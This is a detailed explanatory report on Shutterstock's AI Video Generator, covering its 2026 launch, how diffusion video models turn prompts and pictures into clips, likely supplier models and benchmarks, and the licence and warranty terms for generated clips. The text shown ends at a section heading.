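# Shutterstock's AI Video Generator: how it works, what its licence covers and what it has meant for the company

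## What did Shutterstock launch in April 2026?

Shutterstock's AI Video Generator is an online tool that makes video clips from a written description or a still picture. Shutterstock, a New York company that licenses photographs, footage and music, announced it on 15 April 2026. Customers use models from other firms, including Google and the AI video company Runway. Shutterstock did not announce a video model of its own, but it adds its library and a licence to use the results in commercial work.

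### How stock media works

Stock media are photographs, video clips, music and other works that people make without a particular buyer in mind. The makers, whom Shutterstock calls contributors, upload their work with keywords, and reviewers check it. Customers then search the collection and pay for a licence, which is permission to use a work. The licence is normally non-exclusive, so a bank and a chain of dentists may use the same photograph on their posters in the same month. Selling one picture many times also keeps its price low. Traditional agencies charged hundreds or thousands of dollars for an image, while online "microstock" companies, including Shutterstock, have sold images for as little as 25 cents. Most of these licences are "royalty-free", which means that the customer pays once and can then use the work repeatedly within the licence's terms.

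The contributor still owns the work. Shutterstock's terms, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Shutterstock continues generative AI push with legal protection for enterprise customers*, give the company only a non-exclusive right to license it, so a photographer can offer the same picture through a rival agency. When a customer pays, Shutterstock keeps part of the money and gives the contributor the rest. The contributor's share starts at 15 percent under the scheme Shutterstock introduced in June 2020.

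Jon Oringer, a programmer and photographer, started Shutterstock with 30,000 of his own pictures and a subscription of $49 a month. The company dates its founding to 2003, though some reference works give 2002. In a customer profile, Runway puts Shutterstock's library at more than 859 million items, with over 200,000 images arriving daily. Runway also reports more than 3.6 million active subscribers, but Shutterstock (2026) counted only 993,000 at the end of March in its first-quarter results. Shutterstock's count covers customers who had bought a monthly product for at least three months in a row. Runway doesn't define its figure, so the lower one is the safer guide. Selling content brought in 89 percent of Shutterstock's revenue that quarter.

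Those customers pay partly for documented permissions. A company that puts a stranger's face in an advertisement wants to know that the stranger agreed to it and that the photographer had the right to sell the picture. In its guidance for contributors, Shutterstock says it rejects content without the proper permissions and wants contributors to be able to prove that they own what they submit. A generated clip has no photographer or sitter to sign a permission, so any confidence customers have in using it must come from something else. Shutterstock's marketing term for that confidence is "commercial-ready".

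### The announcement of 15 April

Shutterstock's launch announcement loosely describes commercial-ready video as video "defined by high-quality standards and clear licensing" (Shutterstock, 2026). This is a product description with no legal standing.

Shutterstock presented the tool as a single place to use several "text- and image-to-video models". Text-to-video models make a clip from a written description of the scene, called a prompt, while image-to-video models make one that starts from or follows a still picture. Shutterstock listed the suppliers as "Google, Runway, and more" but did not name any model or version.

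Shutterstock says customers can start from a prompt, a still image, their own brand assets or an item from its library. Technically, these look like two routes, one starting from text and the other from an image, since an image-to-video model would animate a customer's product photograph and a stock photograph in the same way. Existing footage would be the exception. Brand assets might well include past commercials, and the library holds many millions of video clips, but nothing in the announcement establishes that customers can upload a video and have the tool alter it.

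The library route is the only one that a customer could not get by going straight to Google or Runway. Someone who finds a nearly suitable photograph of a mountain cabin can, in principle, animate it instead of describing a cabin in words. Shutterstock emphasised this, promising that customers need not start from scratch.

Shutterstock announced the generator for "teams of all sizes", at every stage from early exploration to the finished campaign. That range includes two rather different jobs. A marketing team that wants to show a client three possible directions for an advertisement needs clips that are quick and cheap to make, and may never use them outside the meeting. If the same team puts a clip on television, it needs good picture quality and a legally sound licence, and it needs to know who pays if somebody objects.

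Paul Teall, the company's vice president of marketplace strategy, said the launch included two free generations so that customers could try the tool. Beyond those, Shutterstock promised "multiple licensing options" but did not list them. It already sells stock works under a standard licence and an enhanced one that permits wider uses, and may have meant these.

Much of what a buyer would want to know is missing:

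- There is no price, either per clip or as part of a subscription.
- There is no maximum clip length and no resolution, so a reader cannot tell whether the output would fill a 30-second advertisement or hold up on a large screen.
- There is no full list of models.
- There is no mention of indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses if a third party brings a claim.

The last omission is the odd one, because Shutterstock (2023) had offered its enterprise customers indemnification for AI-generated images nearly three years earlier. Shutterstock promoted the video tool for its "clear licensing", so it would probably have mentioned indemnification if the same promise had applied from the first day. Video customers may still have had the protection without Shutterstock advertising it.

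Shutterstock did not specify whether the free trial includes a licence to publish the clips it generates. In its image tool, generating a picture and licensing it have been separate steps, and people try many versions but license few. If video works the same way, trial customers might be able to watch a clip but not yet publish it. Shutterstock also did not say whether finished clips stay private to the customer who made them, which matters given what it had earlier done with generated images.

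### How the press covered it

Outside coverage fills none of these gaps because nearly all of it repeats the announcement. Martechvibe's *Shutterstock Launches AI Video Generator* reproduces the text almost word for word, including Teall's remarks. TechIntelPro's *Shutterstock Launches AI Video Generator with Leading Models for Commercial Use* (2026), published a day after the launch, adds a short list of highlights and credits PR Newswire, a press release distribution service. MarTech Series' *Shutterstock Expands Commercial-Ready GenAI Solutions with AI Video Generator* keeps even the company's headline.

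One piece, Koll's *Lights, Camera, AI* on the blog Footage Secrets, is in its author's own words, but it reads as an advertisement. Koll tells readers that professionals had been waiting for something "both high-quality and legally safe" and that the wait is over. The two illustrations are samples that carry Shutterstock's copyright line, and he doesn't describe any clip he made himself. He adds that every registered user receives two free credits, which suggests that people could try the tool without a paid subscription. He also invites readers to make their first "commercially usable" video with those credits, but this is a blogger's promotional claim and doesn't settle whether Shutterstock allows commercial use of free clips.

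No independent report or hands-on test of the generator appears to have come out by early December 2026, so claims about its quality and ease of use rest on Shutterstock's own statements. This is a little surprising for a listed company with close to a million subscribers, though perhaps less so given that reviewers can test the underlying models elsewhere. The 2023 launch of Shutterstock's image generator got at least slightly better coverage. TechRadar's *Top stock photo site gets AI image generator* also relied on the company's statement, but it connected the launch with promises Shutterstock had made to artists some months before.

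### From still pictures to video

Those promises date from 25 October 2022, when Shutterstock announced a plan for AI-generated content that included wider partnerships with OpenAI and the Korean company LG, and a Contributor Fund to pay people whose works had been used to train AI models. On 25 January 2023, Shutterstock (2023) opened an AI image generator to all its customers worldwide as part of their existing subscriptions. They could type a word or phrase in any of more than 20 languages, choose a style, and receive pictures ready to license. In a later release, Shutterstock described the generator as powered by DALL·E, OpenAI's image model.

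Shutterstock has therefore offered other companies' models from the beginning, but its sales pitch has changed. In 2023 Paul Hennessy, then chief executive, emphasised where the technology came from and said that the company made sure artists whose works had helped to develop the models were "recognized and rewarded". Shutterstock told contributors that its partners had trained the technology on datasets licensed from its own library. The April 2026 announcement has no comparable statement about the models in the video tool. It advertises Shutterstock's "rights-cleared" training data only as a separate product for AI developers.

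Shutterstock's earlier rules for AI images bear on video. It told contributors that generated images would go to the customer who requested them and also into the general collection, for other customers to license. From August 2023, customers could also alter a contributor's photograph with AI before buying it, for example by extending the scene beyond the original frame. The altered version went only to the customer who downloaded it, and the original photographer received all of the royalty. A video clip that begins from a library photograph could plausibly fall under either rule, and Shutterstock did not specify which in its April announcement.

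The second decision was to refuse AI-generated work from contributors, a policy still in force when Shutterstock last updated its guidance in April 2024. The company argued that no individual can own a model's output, because models draw on the work of many artists. It also said it cannot check which model made a submitted picture, so it cannot pay the artists whose work was used. Adobe Stock, a competitor, began accepting such submissions in December 2022, and by April 2025 they made up nearly half of its collection. Shutterstock conceded that its policy might look contradictory, since it was selling AI images itself. The second reason is fairly consistent with those sales, because a company that supplies the generator knows which model it is running. The first is harder to reconcile with them. If nobody can own an AI picture that a contributor made elsewhere, it is not obvious why one made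 on Shutterstock's site would be different.

Runway began working with Shutterstock in early 2024, first as a buyer of training data and later as a supplier. Members of Shutterstock's product teams described the relationship in the interview that accompanies Runway's profile. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in late 2025 or early 2026, because they mention features planned for 2026 and a video tool still in testing. By then, Shutterstock's image generator included Runway's image model, and customers liked what the team called its more cinematic look. A video platform was in beta testing. Some customers had early access to image-to-video, which the rest would get later, and full generation from both text and images was to follow. The April launch completed that plan and added Google's models.

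The same interview is the closest thing to evidence of how people use these tools. Shutterstock's staff said that major uses included ideation and storyboarding (sketching out a film shot by shot), and that a growing portion of generated content was being licensed, though they gave no percentages. They also said that customers who had made a clip wanted to know whether to extend it or edit it next, and that functions for this were planned for 2026. Both companies were promoting their products, so their optimism is weak evidence, but the admission that early users ran out of options after making a clip is believable. Runway says that 350,000 assets have been generated with its models, but does not specify the period. By comparison, Shutterstock's customers made 104.1 million paid downloads in the first quarter of 2026.

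### The June relaunch

The video generator was a headline product only briefly. Two weeks before launching it, Shutterstock (2026) had released an app inside ChatGPT that lets people search for stock images, video and music during a conversation. On 11 June, Shutterstock (2026) combined the app, the image and video generators and the editing tools into what it called a "human-led, AI-powered creative platform". It listed eight features, with image and video generation together on one line.

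Some of the other items on the list change how the generator works. Model Match chooses a model to suit the customer's prompt, and a first-frame reference lets the customer set a clip's opening image. The list also includes "indemnification backed by human review for AI-generated content", which was missing in April, but with no details of which customers it protects or up to what amount. Shutterstock added that contributors still earn royalties when customers edit their work with AI tools and license it through the platform.

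In June Shutterstock also put the human-made library first, whereas in April it had led with the models and offered the library as one of several places to start. It now presented AI as a way to turn a nearly right picture into the right one, much the same argument it had made to contributors for its editing tools in 2023. It still did not state the price, clip length or resolution. Six weeks later, on 23 July, Shutterstock (2026) opened its Unlimited subscriptions to customers worldwide, with library downloads and AI tools in the same plan.

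## How does the tool turn a prompt or a picture into video?

Shutterstock has described what customers put into the video generator and roughly what they get back, but almost nothing about the steps between. Most of those steps can be reconstructed, because the suppliers also sell their models elsewhere with better documentation, and most leading video models work in broadly the same way.

### One request, from prompt to download

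When Shutterstock launched the tool, it documented two ways to start a video, from a typed description or from a photograph in its library. For example, a travel company that wants a few seconds of a mountain cabin at dusk, with smoke rising from the chimney, could type that description or pick a photograph of a cabin.

The next step is probably prompt enhancement. Shutterstock listed this feature in June, explaining only that it is for "richer queries". In comparable tools, a language model rewrites a short prompt as a longer one, so "cabin at dusk, smoke" might become a paragraph with a slow camera movement, low orange light and snow on the roof. Developers train video models on clips paired with detailed captions, so a detailed prompt usually works better. People can also add the detail themselves. Google Cloud's *Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform video generation prompt guide* shows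 them how to break an idea into components, starting with the subject, which is the person or thing at the centre of the action. Automatic rewriting can add details the customer didn't want, such as the snow. Shutterstock did not explain whether customers can read the longer prompt, correct it or switch the feature off.

Model Match then picks a model, and Shutterstock's system presumably sends the request to the company that runs it. According to Runway's customer story, Shutterstock connects to Runway through an API, which lets one company's software send jobs to another's. Runway's models therefore most likely generate the video on computers that Runway owns or rents. Google sells similar access to its Veo video models through its cloud service, but it is only an inference that Shutterstock buys access there.

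If the inference is right, customers have to satisfy both Shutterstock's rules and Google's. Google Cloud blocks prompts that break its guidelines, so it could reject a prompt that Shutterstock would accept. The customer's material would also leave Shutterstock's systems. This matters little for a stock photograph of a cabin, but a manufacturer animating a picture of an unreleased car would want to know who receives it and how long they keep it. Neither the April nor the June announcement covers this.

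The customer then watches the clip and decides whether to keep it. The older image tool is the best guide to how this step works. In December 2024, Shutterstock said its *ai image generator* would produce a handful of images within 10 to 15 seconds. Customers could then edit their text and try again, or license a picture they liked. Video probably works the same way but more slowly, since a clip holds far more data than a picture.

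The last step is to license and download the clip. Shutterstock says it licenses the clips but does not specify the file format. It also advertises human review as part of its legal protection. Presumably a person must review a clip before the protection applies, but Shutterstock does not say when this happens or how long it takes.

### Compressing the video

Google's technical report on Veo 3 (2025), the predecessor of its current Veo 3.1 model, describes a method called latent diffusion. The developers compress video into a much smaller set of numbers, train a network to remove noise from those numbers, and then expand the result into frames. Runway has published less about its recent work. Its announcement of Gen-4.5 (Runway, 2025) credited advances in "pre-training data efficiency and post-training techniques" and named the Nvidia chips it used, but did not describe the model's structure.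 A researcher then at Runway co-wrote the 2022 paper that popularised latent diffusion for images, so it would be a little surprising if the company had moved to something wholly different.

Wan, a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an easier source of actual numbers because Alibaba has published both the design and the trained models. Wan is only an example here, as there is no evidence that Shutterstock offers it.

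Uncompressed video takes up an enormous amount of space. Each frame is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue. Consider a five-second clip that is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high (the format known as 720p), at 24 frames a second. This is one of the settings for Gen-4.5 in Adobe's *Generate videos using partner models*, a guide to the outside models in Adobe's own creative software. Counting the opening frame separately gives 121 frames, so the clip contains:

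1,280 × 720 × 3 × 121 = 334,540,800 numbers

Training a network directly on lists of that length would take a great deal of computation, so developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns a clip into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into a clip. During training, the developers adjust both networks to make the reconstructed clip look as close as possible to the original.

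The encoder in Wan 2.1 shrinks the width and height by a factor of eight each. It also merges every four frames into one time step, except for the first frame, which keeps a time step of its own. At each remaining position it stores 16 numbers instead of three. The width falls from 1,280 to 160, the height from 720 to 90, and the 121 frames become 31 time steps:

160 × 90 × 16 × 31 = 7,142,400 numbers

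The latent is about 47 times smaller than the clip. Most of this reduction loses little information, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, as do neighbouring frames. A cabin wall, for example, barely changes in the twenty-fourth of a second between frames. But the compression does lose some information, mostly fine detail. Small lettering and distant faces degrade first, which is a problem for advertisers whose products have labels.

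### Training a network to remove noise

The next stage starts with the latent of a real clip. The developers mix it with random noise, rather like the static on an untuned television, and train a second network to work out how to undo the mixing. Google describes this step for Veo 3 in words. The version below, called flow matching, is the one that Wan uses:

zₜ = (1 − t) x + t ε

L(θ) = E ‖ f(zₜ, t, c; θ) − (ε − x) ‖²

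The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the latent of a real training clip.
- ε is random noise, a list of the same length as x.
- t is the amount of noise, from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (nothing but noise).
- zₜ is the resulting mixture.
- c is the caption, which a separate text network has converted into numbers.
- f is the network in training, and θ stands for its adjustable settings, of which there are billions.
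- ‖ ‖² means squaring the error at every position and adding up the squares.
- E means taking the average over many clips, captions, noise samples and values of t.
- L(θ) is the resulting average error, which training tries to make as small as possible.

The network's target, ε − x, is the direction from the clean clip to the noise, so following it backwards leads from the noise to the clip. Suppose a clip consists of one number, x = 2, with noise ε = −1 and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the target is −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting 0.25 × (−3) from 1.25 gives 2, the original clip. If the network predicted −2 instead of −3, its squared error would be 1, and training would adjust θ to reduce it.

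When a customer requests a clip, there is no original to recover, so the system starts from pure noise, at t = 1. It applies the network typically a few dozen times, subtracting a small part of the predicted direction each time. Early steps settle the broad layout, such as where the cabin stands and which way the camera moves, and later ones fill in the texture of the logs. The same prompt can produce two quite different cabins if the starting noise is different. Adobe lets customers fix the starting noise with a "seed" number, so repeating the seed, prompt and settings produces a similar clip. Shutterstock has not listed a seed control among its features.

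The formula rewards a network for matching its training clips and has no term for gravity, momentum or the number of fingers on a hand. A model picks up any regularity in these matters from examples, so it tends to be most reliable for scenes that resemble many of them. It can probably render smoke rising from a chimney correctly, but probably not an unusual machine with interlocking parts.

### Steering with the text

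The caption is already part of training, but its influence on the result is often too weak. In 2022 Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, then at Google, published a remedy called classifier-free guidance, which has become standard. Developers leave the caption blank for a fraction of the training examples, so that the same network also learns to work without one. At each step of generation, the system runs the network twice and exaggerates the difference:

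g = f(zₜ, t, ∅; θ) + w [ f(zₜ, t, c; θ) − f(zₜ, t, ∅; θ) ]

Here c is the customer's prompt, ∅ is the blank one, g is the direction the system uses, and w is the guidance strength. The other symbols are as before. With w = 1, the blank-prompt terms cancel and the formula returns the ordinary prediction. Higher values push harder towards the prompt. If the network's output at some position is −2 without the prompt and −3 with it, then w = 5 gives −2 + 5 × (−1) = −7.

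Guidance roughly doubles the computing because the network runs twice, although developers have found ways to train faster models that avoid this. Too much guidance also makes clips look garish and alike. Neither Google nor Runway publishes the guidance strength it uses, and Shutterstock has not announced a way for customers to change it.

The decoder then expands the finished latent into frames. Veo 3 also generates sound, by removing noise from the video and audio latents together, according to Google's report on the model. This helps keep speech in time with lips and a crash in time with a falling plate. A separate sound model would have to infer the timing from the finished frames.

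The same arithmetic helps explain why clips are so short. Wan's network groups the latent into blocks of two by two positions, which makes 45 × 80 × 31 = 111,600 blocks for the example above. Parts of the network compare every block with every other, or about 12.5 billion pairs. A ten-second clip has 219,600 blocks and about 48 billion pairs, so doubling the length nearly quadruples this part of the work. Developers can instead generate long videos in sections, but then they have to keep the cabin from changing between sections.

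### Starting from a picture

An image-to-video model works the same way but also uses the customer's picture. The encoder compresses the picture, and the system gives the result to the network at every denoising step, along with a marker showing that it belongs at the beginning of the video. In one common design, the video's first time step stays free of noise while the network removes noise from the others. The network learned to produce continuations that fit the picture by training on real clips and their opening frames.

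The opening picture seems both to set a starting position and to supply people and objects that the model can use later in the clip. *First Frame Is the Place to Go for Video Content Customization* describes the first frame as a memory where the model stores these, and reports experiments on a Wan 2.2 model with 14 billion parameters. With only 20 to 50 training examples and no change to the network's structure, the researchers got the model to take separate items from the opening image and combine them in new scenes. The work doesn't cover Google's or Runway's models, but it is consistent with how their users already use reference pictures.

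The practical reason to start from a picture is that it gives the user more control. A 720p image contains about 2.8 million numbers, while a prompt might have 30 words. A photograph fixes the exact spacing of the cabin's windows and the shape of the ridge behind it, which no sensible prompt could describe. Elwyn, in *The Beginner's Guide to AI Video*, gives two reasons to begin with a still. It leaves the model less to interpret, and it costs less to generate than a clip, so it makes sense to get the look right first. Adobe's *firefly video guide* also recommends using a reference image wherever possible.

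This is an advantage for a stock library, because many of its photographs have better lighting and composition than a customer could describe in a sentence.

The picture leaves the motion open. The smoke could drift left or right, and if the camera moves around the cabin, the model has to invent a back wall that isn't in the photograph. Some models also accept a closing frame, which narrows the possibilities further. Even the opening frame may not be reproduced exactly, because it goes through the same lossy compression as the rest of the video, so customers may want to check any logo in the shot.

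### Content reference, first-frame reference and Model Match

Shutterstock's June announcement has only one line about its two picture features, content reference and first-frame reference. Shutterstock says they help users build from existing assets, "maintain visual consistency" and guide the output. First-frame reference is easy to understand because it matches the method just described, but content reference is less clear.

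Shutterstock doesn't define "content reference", but Runware's *image inputs*, a guide by a company that sells access to many AI models, suggests a likely meaning. Wan 3.0, the model it covers, accepts pictures in two roles. A frame image appears on screen at a set moment, almost pixel for pixel. A reference image never appears and only shows the model what a person or product looks like. If a photograph of a blue suitcase on a white background is used as the opening frame, the clip opens on that white background. If the photograph is used as a reference, the suitcase could appear on a cabin porch instead. If content reference works this second way, it would suit advertisers who need one product in several scenes. But the phrase might also mean borrowing a picture's composition.

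Model Match is the more distinctive feature. Shutterstock calls it proprietary technology that connects each prompt with the model "best suited to the creative task" and says it removes the guesswork. It addresses a real problem, since few marketing staff want to keep up with the strengths of a dozen models. Some choices are also mechanical; for example, a request for dialogue needs a model that generates sound.

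Shutterstock might have built Model Match with a list of simple rules or with a small model trained on people's past choices. It is well placed to train such a model, because its data business sells AI developers benchmarking services and "structured preference data", which records which outputs people prefer. Whether Model Match uses any of that is a guess.

Shutterstock hasn't named the models that Model Match chooses between, or published any test showing that it chooses well. "Best suited" could refer to picture quality, speed or a mix of factors that includes what each supplier charges Shutterstock. A company that sells generations at a set price has an incentive to favour cheap models. There is no evidence that Shutterstock does this, but customers can't check. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether Model Match handles video or only still images.

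It also leaves open whether customers can overrule the choice. The *ai video generation prompt book* from getimg.ai, a competing service, describes a similar automatic mode that picks the model and enhances the prompt. It recommends leaving the mode on, but also explains how to choose a model manually or turn enhancement off. Manual choice is important for campaigns that run over several weeks. If a client has approved the look of one clip, the agency wants the next from the same model, but an automatic selector might switch models because the new prompt mentions rain.

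### Which models, and what they can do

Shutterstock has still not disclosed which Google and Runway models the video tool uses. In July 2026, The Dead Pixels Society's *Amid financial turmoil, Shutterstock unveils unlimited downloads plan* reported that the new subscriptions included models from OpenAI, Google, Runway "and more". That list doesn't separate image models from video models, and OpenAI has long supplied Shutterstock with image models.

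The tool's likely models are Runway's Gen-4.5 and Google's Veo 3.1, though both are educated guesses. Runway released Gen-4.5 on 1 December 2025, four and a half months before Shutterstock's launch, and said then that it would add image-to-video later. Shutterstock's early testers were using image-to-video around that time, so they may well have had an older Runway model, but Gen-4.5 would have been the natural choice by the April launch. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* describes the model as the company's leading one for video generation.

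Adobe also offers these models and publishes their settings. The table shows the settings listed in Adobe's software on 9 June 2026, all at 24 frames a second.

| Model | Resolution | Clip length | Sound | Pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 720p | 5, 8 or 10 seconds | No option listed | First frame |
| Google Veo 2 | 720p | 5 seconds | No option listed | First frame |
| Google Veo 3.1 and 3.1 Fast | 720p or 1080p | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | Optional | First and last frames |

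Adobe's instructions list the lengths in the bottom row under "Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast", but its menu offers only the 3.1 versions, so the label is probably old. Veo 3.1 also accepts up to three reference images, but only for eight-second widescreen clips. Model Match would need to account for this restriction, since a customer who supplies two reference pictures and wants a vertical clip for a phone couldn't use Veo 3.1 on these settings.

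The table gives a fair idea of clip length and resolution, though Shutterstock may have negotiated different settings, and a model's maker sometimes offers more through one channel than another. A 30-second advertisement would take at least three clips from Gen-4.5 or four from Veo 3.1, and someone would have to join them and keep the cabin looking the same throughout. A 720p frame has one ninth as many pixels as a 4K television, and a 1080p frame has a quarter. Either resolution is fine for social media and for showing ideas to a client, but a broadcaster might want the clip enlarged with other software first.

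The unnamed suppliers covered by "and more" could offer models that exceed these limits. Adobe's list also includes Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Ray3.14, from the American company Luma. Kling 3.0 makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound, and Ray3.14 makes video at up to 4K resolution. Shutterstock has not mentioned either model.

Any such table dates quickly. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists many new models added in the autumn of 2026, many of them from other companies. On 10 November Runway added Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which generates video with synchronised sound from a text prompt. Two days later it added Seedance 2.5 Flash, a model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that accepts up to ten pictures, five videos and five audio clips as references. Runway's customers can also make fast, low-resolution drafts with Seedance 2.5 and then enhance their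 favourite to as much as 4K. Shutterstock pitched its tool for both early exploration and finished campaigns, so a draft mode would suit it well, but the company hasn't announced one.

Runway now sells access to other companies' models as well as its own. Shutterstock would struggle to compete with it on model choice alone.

### How well do the models perform?

Runway claimed that in Gen-4.5's videos objects move "with realistic weight, momentum and force", liquids flow properly and fine details such as hair stay coherent as they move. Runway chose the clips on its announcement page, so they show what the model can do on a good attempt but not how often it succeeds.

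Runway also quoted one outside result. On 30 November 2025, Gen-4.5 led the text-to-video ranking of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 1,247 Elo points. Artificial Analysis shows people two clips made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and asks which one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings using a system that began in chess, in which only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is:

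P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57 percent of comparisons, and a 10-point lead to about 51 percent, so the first-place model may be only slightly ahead. Each vote also records only an overall preference, so a better-looking clip can beat a more accurate one. The ranking that Runway quoted covers only text-to-video, whereas Shutterstock's most distinctive feature is animating pictures from its library.

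The Physics-IQ benchmark comes closer to that use. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, such as collisions and flowing liquids, twice from each of three angles, producing 396 videos. They gave each model the opening of a video, in most cases a single frame, and had it generate the next five seconds. Then they measured how closely the movement matched the real footage in location, timing and amount. A score of 100 percent meant that the generated clips matched the real footage as closely as two real takes of the same event matched each other. No model in the original study reached 30 percent. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest on physics, even though its clips were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real footage.

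For *VideoPhy-2* (2025), Bansal, Peng and colleagues generated clips of 200 kinds of action, from sports to handling objects, and had people rate whether each clip matched its prompt and obeyed physical common sense. On a deliberately difficult set of prompts, the best model succeeded at both only 22 percent of the time. Violations of the conservation of mass and momentum were especially common, as when an object grows or speeds up for no reason. A cabin with a smoking chimney is far easier for a model to generate than a pole vault, as are most of the calm scenes that advertisers buy from stock libraries.

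Both studies predate Gen-4.5 and Veo 3.1. Physics-IQ included Runway's Gen-3, which is at least one generation behind anything Shutterstock is likely to have launched with in April 2026. Newer models have almost certainly improved on those scores. Of the three results, only the Artificial Analysis ranking is for a model that might be in the tool, Gen-4.5, and Shutterstock has not confirmed that the tool uses it.

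## What may a customer do with a generated clip, and who pays if there is a claim?

In its April announcement, Shutterstock called the generator's output "licensable". A customer could easily take that word to mean more than permission to use a clip. Suppose the travel company puts its cabin clip in an advertisement, and a photographer thinks the clip copies her picture. Shutterstock's licence can't give permission on her behalf, so she can still sue. A warranty would be a statement in the contract that the clip infringes nobody's rights, and Shutterstock would have broken the contract if the statement were false. An indemnity would cover the travel company's losses from her claim, usually up to a limit.

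The April announcement covered the licence and left out the other two.

### Which terms apply

Shutterstock's *Terms of Service*, effective 17 May 2022, contain a licence, a warranty and an indemnity for stock works. Shutterstock's *License history* still listed these terms as current in November 2024, but it is unclear whether Shutterstock has replaced them since. They predate the video generator and contain nothing about AI-generated content, so they are only a guide to what a customer's rights might be in 2026.

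Each time a subscription renews, the terms in force on the day of that payment replace the earlier ones and apply to everything downloaded under the subscription. Someone who joined in 2023 and pays monthly would therefore license a clip made in 2026 under the terms in force at their latest payment.

Some evidence suggests that the main points still apply. Shutterstock's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, from its report for the quarter to June 2026, describe a standard indemnity with the same $10,000 limit and the same exclusion for customers' own changes. But at least one newer product has different rules. Subscription Insider reports that the Unlimited plans require another download for each new use, whereas the 2024 terms let customers reuse most stock works for ever.

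The generator might also have separate terms. In the 2024 document, Shutterstock directs anyone who subscribes to a "service" to a set of software terms, which could well include rules for AI tools.

If the ordinary terms apply, they seem to cover a generated clip. They define video to include "any moving images", and content as everything available for licence on the site. Shutterstock told subscribers in *Make stock your own with creative AI*, a page archived in November 2024, that they could download generated still images under a standard or an enhanced licence, with the usual rights. The same two licences are probably available for generated video.

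### Where a clip may run

Both video licences in the 2024 terms are worldwide, permanent and non-exclusive, and both allow editing. They differ mainly in where the customer can show the result.

| Use | Standard video licence | Enhanced video licence |
|---|---|---|
| Productions on the web, social media and apps | Audience of up to 500,000 | Any audience |
| Broadcast, cable, streaming services and cinemas | Not allowed | Allowed |
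| Live performances | Up to 500,000 people in total | Any audience |
| Digital templates for resale | Not included | Up to 1,000 template licences |

An advertisement on a streaming service such as Hulu needs the enhanced licence even if only a few thousand people see it. The audience limit is harder to apply online. Shutterstock doesn't define an audience for video, so a person who sees the same advertisement four times might count once or four times. A paid social media campaign can pass half a million views in days, perhaps before the agency notices. The standard licence also lists use "on websites" separately and gives no audience figure for it, so a clip that loops on the travel company's own home page may have no limit.

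The default licence in the 2024 terms covers one person. A designer who wants to share an account with two colleagues needs a team subscription or an account with Premier, Shutterstock's service for larger organisations.

Several restrictions in the terms matter more once a customer can change what a picture shows. Customers may not portray a person in a way that a reasonable person would find offensive, and Shutterstock's examples include tobacco advertising, political endorsements and illness. With a still photograph, a customer would usually break this rule by putting the picture in the wrong place, such as beside a cigarette slogan. With an image-to-video model, the customer can make a woman on the cabin porch, a real person who agreed to a photograph, light a cigarette. The rule covers any person depicted, so it would probably also apply to a woman the model had invented, even though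 there would be no real person to offend.

Customers also may not use news pictures and other works marked "Editorial Use Only" for advertising, even "for reference". That phrase predates Shutterstock's content reference feature but fits it. An agency that used a news photograph of a footballer to guide an advertisement would break the terms, even if the photograph never appeared on screen. Shutterstock has not disclosed whether the generator blocks such pictures.

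Another rule forbids customers from presenting a work as their own creation, or as the creation of anyone other than the copyright holder. This is hard to apply to a generated clip, because the customer prompted it and it may have no copyright holder.

Shutterstock has advised customers who use AI images commercially to avoid recognisable trademarks, landmarks and public personalities. A generated stranger needs no signed release because the image doesn't depict a particular person, but using a celebrity's name in a prompt is unsafe. A prompt for "mountains" draws on pictures of mountains from everywhere, while "Wicklow Mountains" draws more heavily on pictures of that range. The travel company would therefore run less risk with an unnamed cabin than with a famous Alpine hotel. The advice is sensible for video too, though it leaves much of the work of avoiding a claim to the person who types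 the prompt.

Enterprise customers could ask their account representative about exclusive rights to a generated image, as they could for a stock photograph. Exclusivity may matter as much as the legal protection to a brand that doesn't want its cabin in a competitor's advertisement.

### The warranty and the "original unaltered form"

In the 2024 terms, Shutterstock warrants that images and video will not infringe copyright, trademarks or other intellectual property, or violate anyone's privacy rights or publicity rights (a person's control over commercial use of their name or likeness). The warranty applies to a work that is "in its original unaltered form" and used in full compliance with the terms and the law.

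For a clip generated from text, the original form is presumably the file that the customer downloads. Hardly any advertisement uses that file unaltered, because an editor has to join several clips to fill 30 seconds, match the colours and add the company's name. The licence permits these changes, but on a strict reading each one takes the clip outside the warranty.

The customer's lawyer could reasonably reply that if the cabin in the original file already copied the photographer's picture, the original infringed, and adding a caption changes nothing. In a separate clause, Shutterstock disclaims losses that arise "as a result of modifications", which implies that harmless edits don't matter. In its June 2026 accounts, it similarly excludes losses only "to the extent" that the customer's modifications or the context caused them. This reading is more sensible and probably what Shutterstock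 intends, but an agency about to spend heavily on airtime would want Shutterstock to confirm it in writing.

Animating a stock photograph is harder to reconcile with the wording. The photograph is a stock work with a warranty, but animating it alters it. Shutterstock could treat the finished clip as a new work with its own warranty, but nothing it has announced confirms this. Even then, the contributor could have granted rights only in the photograph, not in anything the model invented, such as the back wall of the cabin. Shutterstock's other main warranty is that contributors have granted it "all necessary rights", but a clip made purely from text has no contributor to grant them.

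The people in the photograph raise a similar difficulty. Shutterstock warns that some works need "additional clearance" if a customer modifies them, and makes the customer responsible for getting it. A release that a person signed for a still photograph might not cover a video in which she walks, smiles and appears to speak. An animated stock photograph has better paperwork than a clip made from text, but the photographer and any person pictured could recognise it and complain.

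Shutterstock gives no warranty for "audio in video" and won't indemnify claims about it. In ordinary footage, a claim might concern a song playing on a radio in the background. A model that generates sound might also produce a voice that resembles an actor's, or a tune close to a famous one. If the 2024 exclusion still applies, the customer bears that risk alone. Removing the sound would avoid the risk, although that is also an alteration. Replacing it with a track from Shutterstock's music library would add little protection, because Shutterstock's liability for music is limited to the fee the customer paid for the track.

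### The $10,000 limit

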